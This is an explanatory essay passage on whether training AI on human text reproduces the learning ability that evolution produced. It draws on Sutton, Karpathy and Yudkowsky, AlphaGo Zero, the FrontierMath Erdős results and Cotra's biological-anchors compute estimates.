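Culture can't be the whole explanation, because it needs a learner that can absorb it. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son. Over nine months she learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never said a word. That is partly because chimpanzees have poor control over their voices, but apes that later learned signs also never came close to a child's use of language. Gua heard much the same language as the boy, but evolution had not given her the same ability to learn it.

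Pretraining does not copy that equipment, so engineers had to find their own learner, the transformer and the procedure that sets its weights, by trial and error. Like the network in Zador's example, it seems to need far more data than a child does. If a child hears ten million words a year, then V3 trained on about 100,000 times as many words as a ten-year-old has heard. But engineers could use the text to test their designs. A slightly better design predicts text slightly better, so they could see partial progress at every stage, whereas natural selection could not act on partial progress at its hard steps.

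Human text indirectly records some of what evolution produced. Writers describe fear, jealousy and hunger, and they take for granted that objects fall and that other people have intentions. A model that predicts their sentences has to pick up these patterns, whether people evolved them or learned them as children. Text contains much less about other evolved abilities, such as balance. Hardly anyone writes down how to stay upright on a wet floor, and most people could not explain it if asked. For abilities like these, engineers have to record people's movements instead of their words. A robot trained on the recordings may still be unable to recover from a slip, because it can end up in positions that the recordings don't cover.

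## Does learning from human output reproduce the ability that produced it?

Critics of language models think pretraining gives a model much of what people know but not their ability to learn and discover. The model would be roughly like a student who has memorized every proof in a library but can't prove anything new. If the rare thing evolution found was a learning algorithm, copying evolution's solution would mean reproducing that ability above all.

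### The case that models only mimic people

Richard Sutton, the co-inventor of temporal-difference learning and author of *The Bitter Lesson*, is one of these critics. In a September 2025 interview, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models mimic people, who have a model of the world, without having one themselves. He said language models can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen.

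Sutton's argument depends on feedback. An agent with a goal can try an action and see whether it brings a reward, so it has a standard for judging its actions. A language model talking to a user gets no such signal, and its weights stay the same even if the user's reply is unexpected. He therefore rejects the common view that pretraining gives reinforcement learning a good starting point. He thinks prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, and that nothing in pretraining defines what the truth is.

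Patel objected that a model with a gold-medal score at the International Math Olympiad seems to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton answered that mathematics is different, because working out the consequences of assumptions is a kind of planning, whereas an agent has to learn how the physical world behaves by acting in it. He conceded that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but said that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad", perhaps because researchers get locked into that approach.

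Since this is a claim about history, a lasting exception would count against it, such as a robot that began with human data and stayed ahead of robots without it as computing power grew. Human games helped AlphaStar greatly, but it is not quite such a case, because DeepMind compared agents trained with and without those games after a fixed amount of training.

Some replies to the critics point out that people are predictors too. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that a person predicts the next piece of sensory data in the same sense that a model predicts the next token. Sutton accepts that animals learn by prediction, but he objects that the model predicts what people write rather than making predictions about the world, as a person does.

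In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton sounds less hostile. He puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence and thinks prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". He expects people to copy trained robots and let the copies keep learning. But he opposes relying on knowledge from people, which he thinks will run out because the internet is finite and the world is vastly bigger.

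David Silver, a former student of Sutton's who led DeepMind's work on Go, wrote the 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* with him. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) describes that paper's thesis as a shift from learning solely from human data to learning through a system's own interactions. Silver and Sutton say that a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. They argue that to get beyond its sources, such a system would have to make predictions, test them and revise its beliefs. A model trained only on text from before 1905 that worked out relativity by itself would be strong evidence against this argument.

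Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that text records too little of the world. In his talks he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. He wants machines to learn from video by predicting an abstract representation of what happens next, instead of predicting words.

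The comparison shows that text is not the only large source of data, but it doesn't show that the missing data is essential. Most of the visual data is redundant because each moment looks nearly the same as the last, and people born blind grow up just as intelligent as others. LeCun's view would be weakened if a system trained mostly on text could plan and act in unfamiliar physical surroundings as well as an animal does.

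### Pretraining as a crude form of evolution

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, disagrees with Sutton about the starting point. In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, from October 2025, he calls pretraining "crappy evolution". A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, so it doesn't learn everything from experience. Evolution built in much of what it needs. Engineers don't know how to rerun evolution, but they can train a network on internet documents, which also builds in a lot before the network has any experience of its own. Karpathy's essay *Animals vs Ghosts* calls pretraining one candidate solution to the "cold start problem".

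At OpenAI, he worked on an agent that learned to use web pages by pressing keys and clicking a mouse. He says the project was far too early, because an agent that clicks at random almost never earns a reward. Engineers now train such agents on top of a language model.

Patel objected that evolution hands down an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, because the genome is much too small to hold the knowledge itself. Filling a network with facts therefore seemed quite different to Patel. Karpathy replied that pretraining does two separate things: it gives the network knowledge, and it builds small internal procedures for learning from whatever input the network is given.

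Researchers call the second ability in-context learning. The model learns from the passage it is reading, without any change to its weights. Suppose the passage pairs 1 with 5, 2 with 7 and 4 with 11, and then gives 10. The next number is 23, because the second number in each pair is twice the first plus three. This rule is specific to the passage, so the model can't recall it from memory and has to work it out while reading. Human writing is full of similar cases, such as a character's invented name or a notation that a textbook defines on page one. A network can predict them well only if it can learn them as it reads.

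So predicting text can produce a learner as well as a store of facts, although its learning procedure may be unlike a brain's. The text may not have to come from people. In 2026 Lee and colleagues first trained a network on grids that changed according to randomly chosen rules, so it had to work out each rule to predict the next symbol. Ordinary training on text then went about 1.5 times as fast. Preparing the network with the grids helped more than preparing it with ten times as much ordinary web text. Part of what human text teaches a model about learning may therefore be available from any source with hidden rules.

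Karpathy has several reservations about his own comparison. He says engineers are building "ghosts" that imitate people, and that these come from a different process than animals do and may be a different kind of intelligence. He also thinks the knowledge models gain in pretraining may hold them back, because they rely on it too much and do badly on things unlike anything on the internet. He would like researchers to remove most of the facts and keep the part that solves problems, which he calls the cognitive core. If nobody could do that without also destroying the problem-solving, his distinction between the knowledge and the problem-solving ability that pretraining produces would look much weaker.

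### Can a predictor surpass the people it predicts?

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a model trained on human text need not be limited to the abilities of the people who wrote it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he gives the example of a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Whoever wrote the list chose the primes first and multiplied them, which is easy. Predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it, which is very hard.

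Other texts can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a paper reports what an experiment found, so a reader who could predict it would know more than the scientists did beforehand. An essay may have taken its author days, but the model has to predict each word in one pass through its layers. Predicting a person's mistake requires knowing the person well enough to foresee it, while making the mistake does not. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, though he says GPT-4, the leading model at the time, was still not as smart as a person in many ways.

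Readers disputed the wording, because many human tasks have no upper limit either and a cleverer person does them better. Yudkowsky confirmed a narrower reading, in which the task is harder than being as good at it as a human. He is right on that reading, but the size of the incentive also matters. Suppose a line of training text gives the product of two 300-digit primes, followed by the primes themselves. A network that cannot factor the product incurs a penalty of about 1,000 bits on the first prime. If V3's 14.8 trillion tokens included a thousand such lines, learning to factor would lower its average penalty by less than a ten-millionth of a bit per token. Getting slightly better at factoring small numbers would not lower the penalty on these lines at all, so, like the ten-dial lock, they give no sign of partial progress.

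Partial progress does bring benefits in other superhuman skills. Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues (2024) showed language models and neuroscientists two versions of a study's summary, one with the real result and one with an altered result. The models picked the real one 81% of the time on average, and the experts 63%. No single scientist has read as much as the models have, so the models' advantage seems to come from combining many people's work.

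A model can also outperform the people it learns from by averaging out their errors. If weak chess players choose the good move 40% of the time and each of six bad moves 10% of the time, a model that learns these frequencies and always plays the most common move will always play the good one. Edwin Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in 2024, when a network trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 played at about 1,500. The gain was smaller when the training games came from stronger players, and averaging cannot help where most people make the same mistake.

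Neither result involves discovering something that none of the sources had found. Yudkowsky's argument shows that the training target doesn't rule out such discoveries, but it doesn't show that training produces them. If models trained only on prediction kept stopping at human level on tasks where better prediction was clearly still possible, that would count against his view.

### Go without human games

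AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that learned Go starting from random moves, is the classic evidence that human examples can be unnecessary. For each move, its network suggested promising options, and the program used them to explore about 1,600 continuations. This search usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training then adjusted the network to suggest the search's choice directly and to predict the winner more accurately, which made the next search stronger.

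Within a day of training, AlphaGo Zero played better than a network that DeepMind had trained on human experts' games, though that network was still better at predicting professional moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It rediscovered many standard human sequences and found others that it eventually played more often. Only late in training did it learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn almost at once.

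This comparison sets pure imitation against trial and reward, so it doesn't show whether human games make a good starting point for trial and reward. A match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master is a closer test, because Master used the same learning method but started from human games. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 89 games out of 100. The human games gave Master no lasting advantage, though they may not be the reason it lost, since it also relied on board features that people had designed by hand. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the success of learning without human knowledge made him feel vindicated, though he thought it "could have gone either way".

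Go suits this method unusually well because engineers can simulate it perfectly. The rules determine the position after each move and who has won, and a computer can play a game without waiting for anything in the outside world. If people played those 4.9 million games one after another, at two hours each, they would need about 1,100 years. A company learning how to run a factory, or a doctor learning which treatments work, has no such simulator, so each trial takes real time and may do harm. Human records are much more valuable in those fields because they contain the results of trials that people have already done.

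### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is more like Go than like running a factory, because a computer can check a proof. In 2025 and 2026 it also became the clearest place to look for models going beyond the human work they learned from. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on 68 unsolved conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or helped to popularize. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogs Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

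Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, and it solved three more.

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 (solved in the official run) | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
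| 126 (solved in the official run) | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 is the oldest of these and the easiest to state. No two different selections from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 add up to the same total. The same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked in 1931 how small the largest of n such numbers can be. Doubling each time gives 2ⁿ⁻¹, and mathematicians had reduced this to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that it could not fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that it can fall below any fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough.

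No proof of any of the 68 was known in August 2026, so Astra could not have copied one from its training data. After a first look at the repeated solutions, Adamczewski and Bloom thought the six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, and the four proofs of problem 126 also used three. We would not expect this variety if the model were reproducing text from its training data.

That precaution was necessary because OpenAI had made this mistake before. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then the company's vice president of science, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom pointed out that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature that his website had missed, which is useful but is retrieval rather than discovery.

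The results also show that such successes were still rare. The attempts together cost more than $220,000 and left 63 of the 68 conjectures unsolved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes such AI breakthroughs as "real but still fairly uncommon". A low score may partly reflect the difficulty of writing proofs in Lean, because a model can find a valid argument and run out of money before formalizing it. More solutions followed quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, counting solutions from any source. Many of them came from a set of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month.

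None of this shows how much of Astra's ability comes from human data. OpenAI pretrained it on human text and then trained it further by reinforcement learning, and the benchmark tests only the finished model. During the test, the model could also draw on human knowledge by searching 476,000 mathematics papers. To separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning, someone would have to give the same reinforcement learning to several versions with different amounts of pretraining, and also test a version that had only pretraining. DeepSeek came closer to this with R1-Zero by measuring a model before and after reinforcement learning, but on problems that people had already solved.

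Solving a famous problem also doesn't guarantee a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that the solution may be a small change to a known method that everyone had overlooked, and that experts need time to tell. If Astra's proofs turn out to be mostly of that kind, they would be evidence that models are very good at recombining what people know. If they contain ideas that change how mathematicians work, the student in the library would be a poor comparison.

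These results don't contradict Sutton's view, because he had already set mathematics apart. Astra could test each step in Lean and get immediate feedback on whether it was valid, which he says ordinary conversation doesn't provide. The benchmark also measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. Erdős was famous for the questions he posed, and many mathematicians consider finding the right question the harder part of research.

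### How much data a learner needs

If pretraining reproduced human learning ability, we might expect models to need about as much data as people do. The comparison of V3 with a child suggests they need vastly more. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles, while a teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours.

Part of the gap comes from an unfair comparison. The teenager has spent sixteen years learning to see, move and guess what other people will do. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much such background matters by asking people to play a simple video game with ladders, spikes and a key. Players finished the normal version in under two minutes, but needed more than twenty minutes when the game was redrawn so that they couldn't tell objects apart by appearance. Most of the researchers' changes to the game left a reinforcement learning agent largely unaffected,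 because it started without background knowledge such as what ladders are for.

The amount of text engineers use is also a poor guide to how much a model needs, because text is easy to get. In the 2023 BabyLM competition, teams trained models on no more than 100 million words, about what a person hears by early adolescence. On the competition's language tests, the best entry outscored models trained on trillions of words. Those tests covered grammar and simple understanding more than facts or hard reasoning, so the result narrows the gap between how much data models and people need for language itself, but not for everything a model learns from text.

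Better algorithms narrow the gap further. In 2024, EfficientZero V2 learned Atari games from about two hours of play each. It built a model of each game, planned with that model, and went back over old experience using its latest skills. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, its mean score across the games was 2.43, but its median was only 1.29. It still did badly on games where rewards are rare, and it used a great deal of computation to make up for the lack of real experience.

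Network size may account for some of the rest. Larger networks generally need less data to reach the same accuracy, and a human brain has at least 10¹⁴ connections, about 150 times the number of weights in R1. This comparison is rough, because a brain connection is not equivalent to a weight. Engineers have had little reason to train very large networks on little data, whereas a brain has only one lifetime to learn in.

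These explanations account for some of the gap, but nobody has shown that they account for all of it. In a fair test, engineers would give one general learning program years of varied experience and then thirty hours of driving practice. No existing program could pass that test. The reason could be a missing algorithm, too little computing power, or both, and we can't tell which from the data comparison alone.

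### Learning on the job

A new employee gets better at the work over months, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed once its developers release it, so what it learns in one conversation is gone by the next unless somebody saves notes for it. The programmer John Carmack writes in his *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025) that such a model can "know everything without learning anything".

In-context learning is a partial substitute. Karpathy compares what is in the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and what is in the current passage to working memory. In their conversation, Patel quantified the difference using the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, that is about 0.07 bits of storage per training token. While reading a passage, the same model stores about 320 kilobytes per token, which is 35 million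 times as much.

That figure exaggerates the difference because it measures storage rather than information. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a token can carry at most about 17 bits, however many kilobytes the model uses to represent it. Measured in information, the ratio is closer to 240 than to 35 million. Even so, a model retains far more of the passage it is reading than of its training text, though it loses its memory of the passage when the passage ends.

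One obstacle to adjusting the weights after release is that networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. Sutton calls this "totally curable" and has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. In 2024 he and his colleagues published a method that kept networks able to learn through long series of tasks by continually resetting a few little-used units. But staying able to learn new things is a different problem from remembering old ones, and nobody has shown that the method solves both in a system as large as today's language models.

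His co-founder Khurram Javed gives the example of a drone that finds its way by echolocation, like a bat. Few people navigate by sound, and none do it while flying, so there are no human recordings to imitate. Experts could build a simulator, but they would first have to understand the problem and then correct the simulator whenever it differed from reality. Javed would rather have the drone learn from its own flights. Sequoia's interviewers objected that some self-driving companies already train mostly in simulation, with good results. He answered that large teams of engineers had to keep repairing those simulations, which is affordable for cars but not for everything people might want a machine to do.

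Sutton thinks learning by trial and error is most of intelligence. He told Patel that understanding a squirrel would get researchers almost all the way to understanding a human, and that language is a "small veneer" on top. Patel replied with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich: a person in the Arctic cannot work out alone how to find, kill and safely eat a seal, and has to imitate people who inherited the method. Sutton agreed, but still regarded imitation as a small addition to trial and error.

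If Sutton is right that models lack the ability to learn throughout their lives, what they lack may not be what was hard to evolve. Octopuses and crows also have this ability, and their separate evolution suggests that it is not exceedingly hard to reach. Only humans developed mathematics and written language, and training on human data has copied those abilities best. However, if the lucky step was the way that nerve cells learn, which humans, crows and octopuses may have inherited from a shared ancestor, then human text does not contain it, and engineers have to find their own way to do the same job.

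## How should the possibility of copying change estimates of how hard AI is?

Most numerical estimates of AI's difficulty are guesses about how much searching engineers still have to do, and several start from the search that evolution did.

### What it would cost to rerun evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation the whole search would take. According to what they call the argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers could breed artificial brains on fast computers, keep the cleverest, and repeat until one matched ours. They counted only nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. Giving each a fruit fly's 10⁵ neurons, which is generous, makes 10²⁴ neurons, and they added a factor of ten for all other animals. A computer would have to simulate these 10²⁵ neurons through a billion years of evolution. They concluded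 that finishing in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second.

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total is 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. Multiplying the estimate's own inputs, with a billion years as about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, suggests that the bottom of this range is a thousand times too low.

| How the model represents a neuron | Operations per second, per neuron | Total (FLOP) |
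|---|---|---|
| As part of a larger group | about 1 | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| As a very simple unit | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| With realistic electrical behavior | 1.2 million | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| With many separate compartments | about 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁵¹ |

The slip matters a little, because the paper claims that even a century of hardware progress would not close the gap. The fastest computer of the time performed 10¹⁶ operations a second, and computers were improving tenfold every 6.7 years, so a century would bring them to about 10³¹. That just reaches the published lower figure but is only a thousandth of the corrected one.

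Engineers could probably manage with far less computation than evolution used, because natural selection does not favor intelligence as such. The drawbacks of a cleverer brain often outweigh its benefits, and much selection went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Engineers could skip all this and give their artificial brains a smooth series of harder and harder intelligence tests, which might take far less computation than simulating a whole life. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten), and that the argument may need savings of as many as thirty.

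None of those savings requires copying anything from a brain. Copying would add another saving by letting engineers start the search partway through. If they could copy the way nerve cells learn, they could start at about the point where the ancestors of octopuses, crows and people diverged. Evolving from there to a crow would probably not require rare luck, though the last step, from ape to human, might.

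### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when a company could afford to train a "transformative" AI model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In her *Draft report on AI timelines*, whose figures she warned were "very much in flux", she estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020, then projected how fast computers would get cheaper, algorithms better and budgets larger. Nobody knew the amount of computation, so she based her guesses on several quantities from biology, which she called anchors. One of them was evolution's total computation.

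Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, summarized her figures in 2022. The last column of the table shows what engineers would already need to have for each amount to be enough.

| Anchor | Median estimate (FLOP) | Weight | What engineers would already have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | A learner about as good as a newborn child |
| Neural network (three versions) | 10³², 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ | 65% together | An ordinary network that runs at the brain's processing speed |
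| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | The brain's speed, and a design as compact as the genome whose contents they must still find |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | Proof that intelligence is possible |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all of these are much too low.

The evolution anchor is the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 10²¹ animals alive at a time, with an average brain like a tiny worm's. Over a billion years, 10⁴¹ FLOP comes to about 3,000 operations per second for each animal, or ten per neuron for a worm with 302 of them. That puts her near the cheapest row of Shulman and Bostrom's inputs. Ahuja and Schmidt, who re-examined this anchor in 2023, proposed 2 × 10⁴⁰ as an upper limit. (Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 10⁴⁵ for the original, which conflicts with the other accounts.)

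The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain does by the age of 32. Cotra estimated that the brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 32 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so the product is 10²⁴. Epoch AI's account starts from 10²⁷, probably to allow for human inventions being less efficient than nature's, as the Wright Flyer was. Cotra then raised the median to 10²⁸, partly because a lower figure would have made it quite likely that a training run the size of AlphaStar's could produce transformative AI, which had not happened.

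This anchor applies both to engineers who have completely copied the brain's learning algorithm, including whatever wiring a baby inherits, and to engineers who have invented something equally good.

Under the genome anchor, engineers copy only the size of evolution's design. They build a system with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, and a training procedure has to find the right values. Training takes 10³³ FLOP, which is enough for about 30 billion years of experience at 10¹⁵ operations per second. It takes this much because nobody can tell whether a change to a learner has helped until the learner has spent months or years learning.

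The three neural network anchors differ in how much experience it takes to show whether a change helped. The estimate is 10³² if a few seconds are enough and 10³⁷ if it takes years. Pretraining on human text belongs at the short end, because the model gets immediate feedback on every word it predicts. Copying human output is therefore a reason to prefer the lowest estimate, even though none of the anchors requires engineers to copy a design from the brain.

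Yudkowsky rejected the whole method, but according to *Bio Anchors*, a review of the dispute, he thought the compute needed for training lies somewhere between that used by evolution and that used in a human childhood. Cotra's median estimates for those two are thirteen orders of magnitude apart. How much of evolution's solution engineers can copy is one of the main things that determine where in that range the figure falls.

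### What the later revisions changed

In 2020, Cotra put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15%, with a median date of about 2050. By the time of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she had moved the median to about 2040. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, from February 2026, attributes most of the error to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Tom Davidson had extended the model in 2023 to include AI that speeds up AI research, and in 2025 John Crox compared both versions with measured trends. Effective computing, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, had grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6. Their forecasts of spending on data centers were roughly right, but algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year, when they had expected a gain of about 30%. With the measured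 trends, Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030.

Cotra based her rate mainly on one study of image recognition, and wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. The anchors mattered much less to the forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that it barely changes if you drop every anchor except a brain-sized network that needs hours or days of experience per lesson, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out.

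Any design borrowed from the brain would also show up as a better algorithm, one that needs less computation for the same result. The measured gains don't show where the ideas came from, but engineers seem to have found most of the important ones themselves. The fastest-moving part of the forecast therefore probably reflects ordinary research rather than copying. This is mild evidence against the view that engineers are stuck without a template, because they have been making threefold gains a year largely without copying the brain.

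### What the gap of fourteen orders of magnitude means

The largest training run with a published estimate used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's figures of September 2025. Cotra's median estimate of evolution's total is about 2 × 10¹⁴ times as much. Companies have probably trained larger models since, but a run ten times as large would close only one of the fourteen orders of magnitude. For several reasons, this gap does not measure the amount of searching that copying saved.

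Evolution's total covers the production of human beings and all other species, while a training run produces a language model. Part of the gap between the two numbers may be work that nobody has done yet.

The two figures also count different parts of the work. Evolution's figure includes all its failures, but the figure for a training run covers only one successful run, not the earlier models and abandoned experiments. More importantly, it leaves out the computation that produced the data. About 100 billion people have ever lived. At 10²⁴ operations per life, their brains performed around 10³⁵ in all, about 200 million times as many as the training run. Most of those operations went into activities such as seeing and walking, and few contributed to the written record, so 10³⁵ greatly overestimates the computation behind human text. But some of it should be counted, because a company that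 trains on human writing benefits from that computation without having to perform it.

Some of the savings need no template. Training corrects billions of weights at once, while an animal's whole life affects natural selection only through how many offspring it leaves. Engineers would have this advantage even if there were no brains to copy. It might account for ten of the fourteen orders of magnitude, with human data accounting for three, or it might account for only two. The size of the gap can't settle this, because any split adds up to the same total. To measure how much copying saves, someone would have to reach the same ability twice, once with the copied material and once without, and compare the resources used. Engineers have come close to doing this in only a few cases. One is Go, where the human games saved nothing in the end.

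The 10⁴¹ FLOP figure is for a planet where the search succeeded. If the Hard Intelligence scenario is true and one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ succeeds, repeating the search blindly would take about 10¹⁰⁴¹ FLOP in expectation. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends Cotra's method as a way to set bounds, and Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she meant to give a "somewhat conservative argument" about a brute-force way of training AI. But evolution's total is a conservative upper bound only if evolution was not very lucky. Copying gives a different upper bound, the resources needed to read and rebuild the brain, which doesn't depend on how lucky evolution was.

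### Byrnes's case against the comparison

Byrnes would drop evolution's figure for another reason. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he argues that people will write the learning algorithm themselves, so nothing like evolution's search will happen. He matches the human genome to the code that engineers write, a childhood to a training run, and an adult to the trained system, which makes the engineers the counterpart of evolution.

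He argues against a scenario in which an automated search does most of the design work and produces a learner that nobody understands and that then works without the search. He notes that people who wanted flapping machines studied animals and aerodynamics, then built and tested things, rather than breeding generations of random machines. People also invented and wrote every well-known learning algorithm. He thinks this is because automated search suits programs that take little compute to run but are extremely complicated, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. It suits learning algorithms poorly, because they rest on a few simple principles but may need weeks on a supercomputer for a single run.

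The length of each trial limits what a search can find. A child takes years to build up common sense, and Byrnes expects an early artificial learner to need at least weeks or months. If each trial takes a month, a ten-year project can run 120 of them in sequence. If each shows only whether the last change helped, together they provide at most 120 bits of guidance, about as much information as fifteen typed characters. A company could run many trials in parallel, but each would cost as much as a full training run.

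He adds that a learner found by blind search would run slowly. To sort a list, for example, it might use millions of multiplications where a programmer would call an ordinary sorting routine.

Byrnes also responds to the point that evolution took a very long time. He argues that a technological civilization needs both a good learning algorithm and a culture full of ideas to learn from. Early humans gained little by sharing ideas if nobody listened, or by listening if nobody shared. Programmers can give a machine humanity's recorded ideas from the start. If he is right, some of evolution's difficulty was in getting culture started, a problem engineers don't have.

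The sharpest reply in the comments accused him of ignoring Sutton's *Bitter Lesson* and research on automated search. One example was *AutoML-Zero* (2020), which describes a search for whole learning programs, built from simple mathematical operations with little human guidance about their form. On small tasks, the search rediscovered simple neural networks and the standard way of training them. Another example was a 2021 experiment by John Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which an evolutionary search arrived at temporal-difference learning.

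Byrnes answered that the 2021 search had chosen only a formula of at most 104 bits, which engineers then inserted into thousands of lines of their own code. They had also made sure beforehand that temporal-difference learning was among the options. He also pointed out that every success in Sutton's *Bitter Lesson* is a learning algorithm that a person wrote. Byrnes has the stronger argument here, since Sutton objected to building in knowledge, not to designing learning algorithms.

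Other commenters made the stronger objection that language models already learn in context, so in a sense training has found a learning algorithm that nobody wrote. Byrnes accepts this but doubts that it is the right kind of algorithm, because he thinks a real learner has to keep changing permanently, as a person does. In *Sharp left turn discourse*, from January 2025, he still expected that the training methods then in wide use would not reach AGI. One commenter took the slow progress of automated search as a modest setback, a reason to expect to need perhaps 10³³ operations instead of 10²⁸. The higher figure happens to match the genome anchor, which estimates the computation needed for this kind of search for a compact learner.

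Byrnes's argument changes what needs to be estimated. If people write the algorithm, computation matters for training it, and something like the lifetime anchor applies. People would search for the algorithm by thinking and running experiments, which no anchor measures. Studying the brain would then shorten the research but not the training run.

### How the estimate depends on what was hard

The argument from problem difficulty assumes that intelligence was not hard to evolve, and the selection effect leaves that assumption in doubt. An argument from copying assumes instead that human intelligence exists, that engineers can read enough of the brain to copy it, and that they can build what they read. The last two assumptions each need their own evidence, which comes from microscopy and laboratory work rather than the fossil record.

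Suppose first that evolution got through the hard step by luck and that engineers can read the resulting brain. The cost of AI then depends on the cost of scanning, measuring and computing, and the rarity of intelligence in the universe has almost no bearing on it. If a human brain performs 10¹⁹ operations a second, as Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, running an emulated newborn to adulthood would take about 10²⁸ FLOP. This matches Cotra's lifetime median only by coincidence. But if engineers can see the brain and still can't tell which feature was the lucky one, they have to search among the candidates.

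If intelligence was hard to evolve because it is intricate, copying it replaces the work of searching for a design with the work of reading the evolved design and building it. Evolution's long history is then evidence of how much work that takes, although the size of the genome limits the amount. In this case, the estimate of how hard AI is should rise each time biologists find unexpected complexity in neurons and fall each time a simple model predicts an animal's behavior, as the model of the feeding fly did.

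When engineers copy only human output, the estimate of how hard AI is depends on what a model can learn from that output. If text contains people's knowledge but not their way of learning, engineers still have to find a learning algorithm, and the possibility that suitable algorithms are rare is as worrying as before. If learning to predict text also gives a model a general way of learning, AI costs as much as a large training run, which companies already pay for. The performance of actual models is much better evidence on this question than the history of evolution.

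### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much the possibility of copying should matter. All the probabilities in it are invented. Call AI "hard to build" if engineers fail to produce a human-level machine within fifty years. Suppose that:

- the chance that intelligence was hard to evolve is 50%;
- if it was not hard to evolve, the chance that AI is hard to build is 20%;
- if it was hard to evolve and no way of copying works, the chance is 90%;
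- if it was hard to evolve but some way of copying works, the chance is back to 20%.

Let c be the chance that some way of copying works, whether through the brain or through human output. Suppose intelligence was hard to evolve, and that AI then has a 0.9 chance of being hard to build if no way of copying works and a 0.2 chance if one does. The overall chance that AI is hard to build is 0.9 × (1 − c) + 0.2 × c, or 0.9 − 0.7c.

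| Chance that copying works (c) | AI hard to build, before the proof | AI hard to build, after the proof | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 90% | 7.4 |
| 0.3 | 44.5% | 69% | 2.8 |
| 0.6 | 34% | 48% | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 23.5% | 27% | 1.2 |

The proof should make someone who is sure that copying won't work much more pessimistic about AI, but it should barely change the estimate of someone who is 90% confident in copying. Most people should be somewhere in the middle rows, where evolution's difficulty is a reason for some pessimism, though a much weaker one than it first appears.

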